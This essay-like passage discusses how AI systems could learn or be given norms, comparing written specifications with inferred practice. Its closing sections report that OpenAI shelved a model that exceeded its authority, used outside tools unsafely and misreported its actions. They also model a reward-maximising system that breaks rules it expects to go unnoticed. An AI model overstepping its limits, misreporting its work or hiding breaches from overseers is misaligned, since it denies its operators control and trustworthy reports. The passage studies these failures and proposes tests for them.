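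The proposal to write standards for each role an AI system fills assumes that people know how to write good ones. Critics doubt that the social sciences can yet predict how a society will work when AI systems fill many of its jobs. Existing norms were also made for people and depend on human limits. A rule that lets anyone write to their representative works because one person can write only so many letters. A powerful AI system could follow the rule and still send every office in the country more letters than it could handle.

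Defenders reply that societies can introduce AI systems gradually, into jobs whose rules people already understand, and adjust the rules as they learn. They add that the alternative, inferring everyone's preferences and planning for all of them, would be even harder. The reply is reasonable if change is gradual, but it is weak if a single developer suddenly has a system that can do most jobs, because nobody would have had time to learn from earlier systems.

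**Doing a task as it was meant.** Some alignment researchers think safety requires less than people in this debate demand. They want AI systems to do particular tasks as the user intended, and would leave the choice of tasks to markets, governments and public pressure, as with other technologies. A system that tries to maximise "the good" needs an almost perfect definition of it, because it will push any error to an extreme, whereas a system that uses common sense to fetch a tray can misunderstand a lot without causing a disaster. Children learn common sense without a theory of ethics, which suggests that machines could too.

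The other side replies that common sense includes many norms. A robot can't know that "a table" means a free table unless it has learned how people reserve tables. Understanding a request does require knowledge of norms, but a system can use a norm to interpret a sentence without adopting it as a goal or judging it to be just. This makes the modest position attractive for short, well-defined tasks. It is weaker for a personal assistant that manages someone's affairs for years, because knowing what the person meant does not settle what to do when their instructions conflict, their values change or their requests harm others.

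### Written specifications

Companies that build chatbots already write down how a model should behave, as in OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026. In the original form of constitutional training, as Levine and colleagues describe it, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against the constitution and revises it. The developers train the model on the revised answers, then have an AI system judge further answers against the constitution and use those judgments for a second round of training. In a related method, deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about written policies before it replies.

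Edelman and colleagues object that text alone leaves too much open to interpretation. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model instructed to be helpful could give them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three are helpful in some sense, and the instruction doesn't specify which sense matters. If the developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions. Edelman and colleagues also warn that political groups will try to get their slogans into the text.

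These criticisms apply best to short lists of principles. A specification that ranks its principles and explains the reasons for them would answer some of the criticisms. Edelman and colleagues similarly exempt the law because it comes with precedents and procedures for interpretation. No one has yet shown that their preferred models do better in a deployed chatbot.

Written rules and inferred norms fail in different ways. Suppose a sign in a cafeteria bans outside food, but regulars bring birthday cakes and the staff lend them plates. A robot that follows the sign will confiscate a child's cake, while one that has watched the room will allow it because it has learned the unwritten exception. But if the staff allow outside food only from regulars and take sandwiches away from tourists, the second robot will learn that distinction too. A tourist can point to the sign and demand that it apply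 to everyone or to no one, but she can't dispute an inferred norm unless somebody puts it into words she can read.

Edelman and colleagues give an example where the rule itself is at fault. An AI moderator with a rule against slurs bans members of a minority who use the words among themselves as a mark of identity. The moderator might learn to avoid this mistake by observing how that community speaks, if it treats the community as a group with its own norms. If it pools everyone's posts, the majority's usage will outweigh the minority's.

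Inference can help a system interpret a specification, and a specification can forbid behavior the system would otherwise learn through inference. When the two conflict, the system should follow the specification on matters its writers considered, such as whether rules apply equally to tourists. Where the writers plainly overlooked a case, such as the birthday cake, practice is the better guide. Telling these cases apart takes judgment, which neither method supplies automatically.

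### Knowing a norm and complying with it

All of these proposals assume that a system that has the right standard will follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan could build a motive to comply into their simulated agents, but developers of language models cannot guarantee that their models will have one.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

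Users and OpenAI set the limits in this case, so the model did not have to infer the norms of a foreign society. OpenAI had also claimed that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the new model was better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early. It sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits and still have it push through obstacles.

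It is unclear from the published accounts whether the model misjudged its limits or recognised them and carried on. The remedy depends on which happened. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent correctly identifies its limits in 95 per cent of tasks and respects them in 80 per cent of those. It then knowingly stays within its limits in 76 per cent of tasks. Perfect knowledge of its limits would raise this only to 80 per cent, while perfect compliance with the limits it recognises would raise it to 95. If the agent identified its limits in only 50 per cent of tasks, better inference would help far more. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in *NormGym* were closer to this second case.

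Better inference could even make poor compliance harder to detect. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a system 5 units of reward, and that its developers impose a penalty of 10 but notice only 30 per cent of breaches. The expected penalty is 3, so a system that only maximises its reward will break the rule whenever it estimates that the chance of being noticed is average. If it also learns which breaches people notice, its developers will see fewer of them, although it will still commit those it expects to go unnoticed. The inaccurate reports that OpenAI found are worrying for this reason, although a model may also misreport its actions because it has lost track of them.

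Testers can partly separate a model's knowledge of norms from its compliance by asking it, before it starts, what it may and may not do, and then comparing its answer with its actions. If it answers that it needs permission to open a file and then opens the file without asking, further study of human norms will not fix the problem. Because the question may remind the model of the limit, testers would also need to observe it on similar tasks without asking first.
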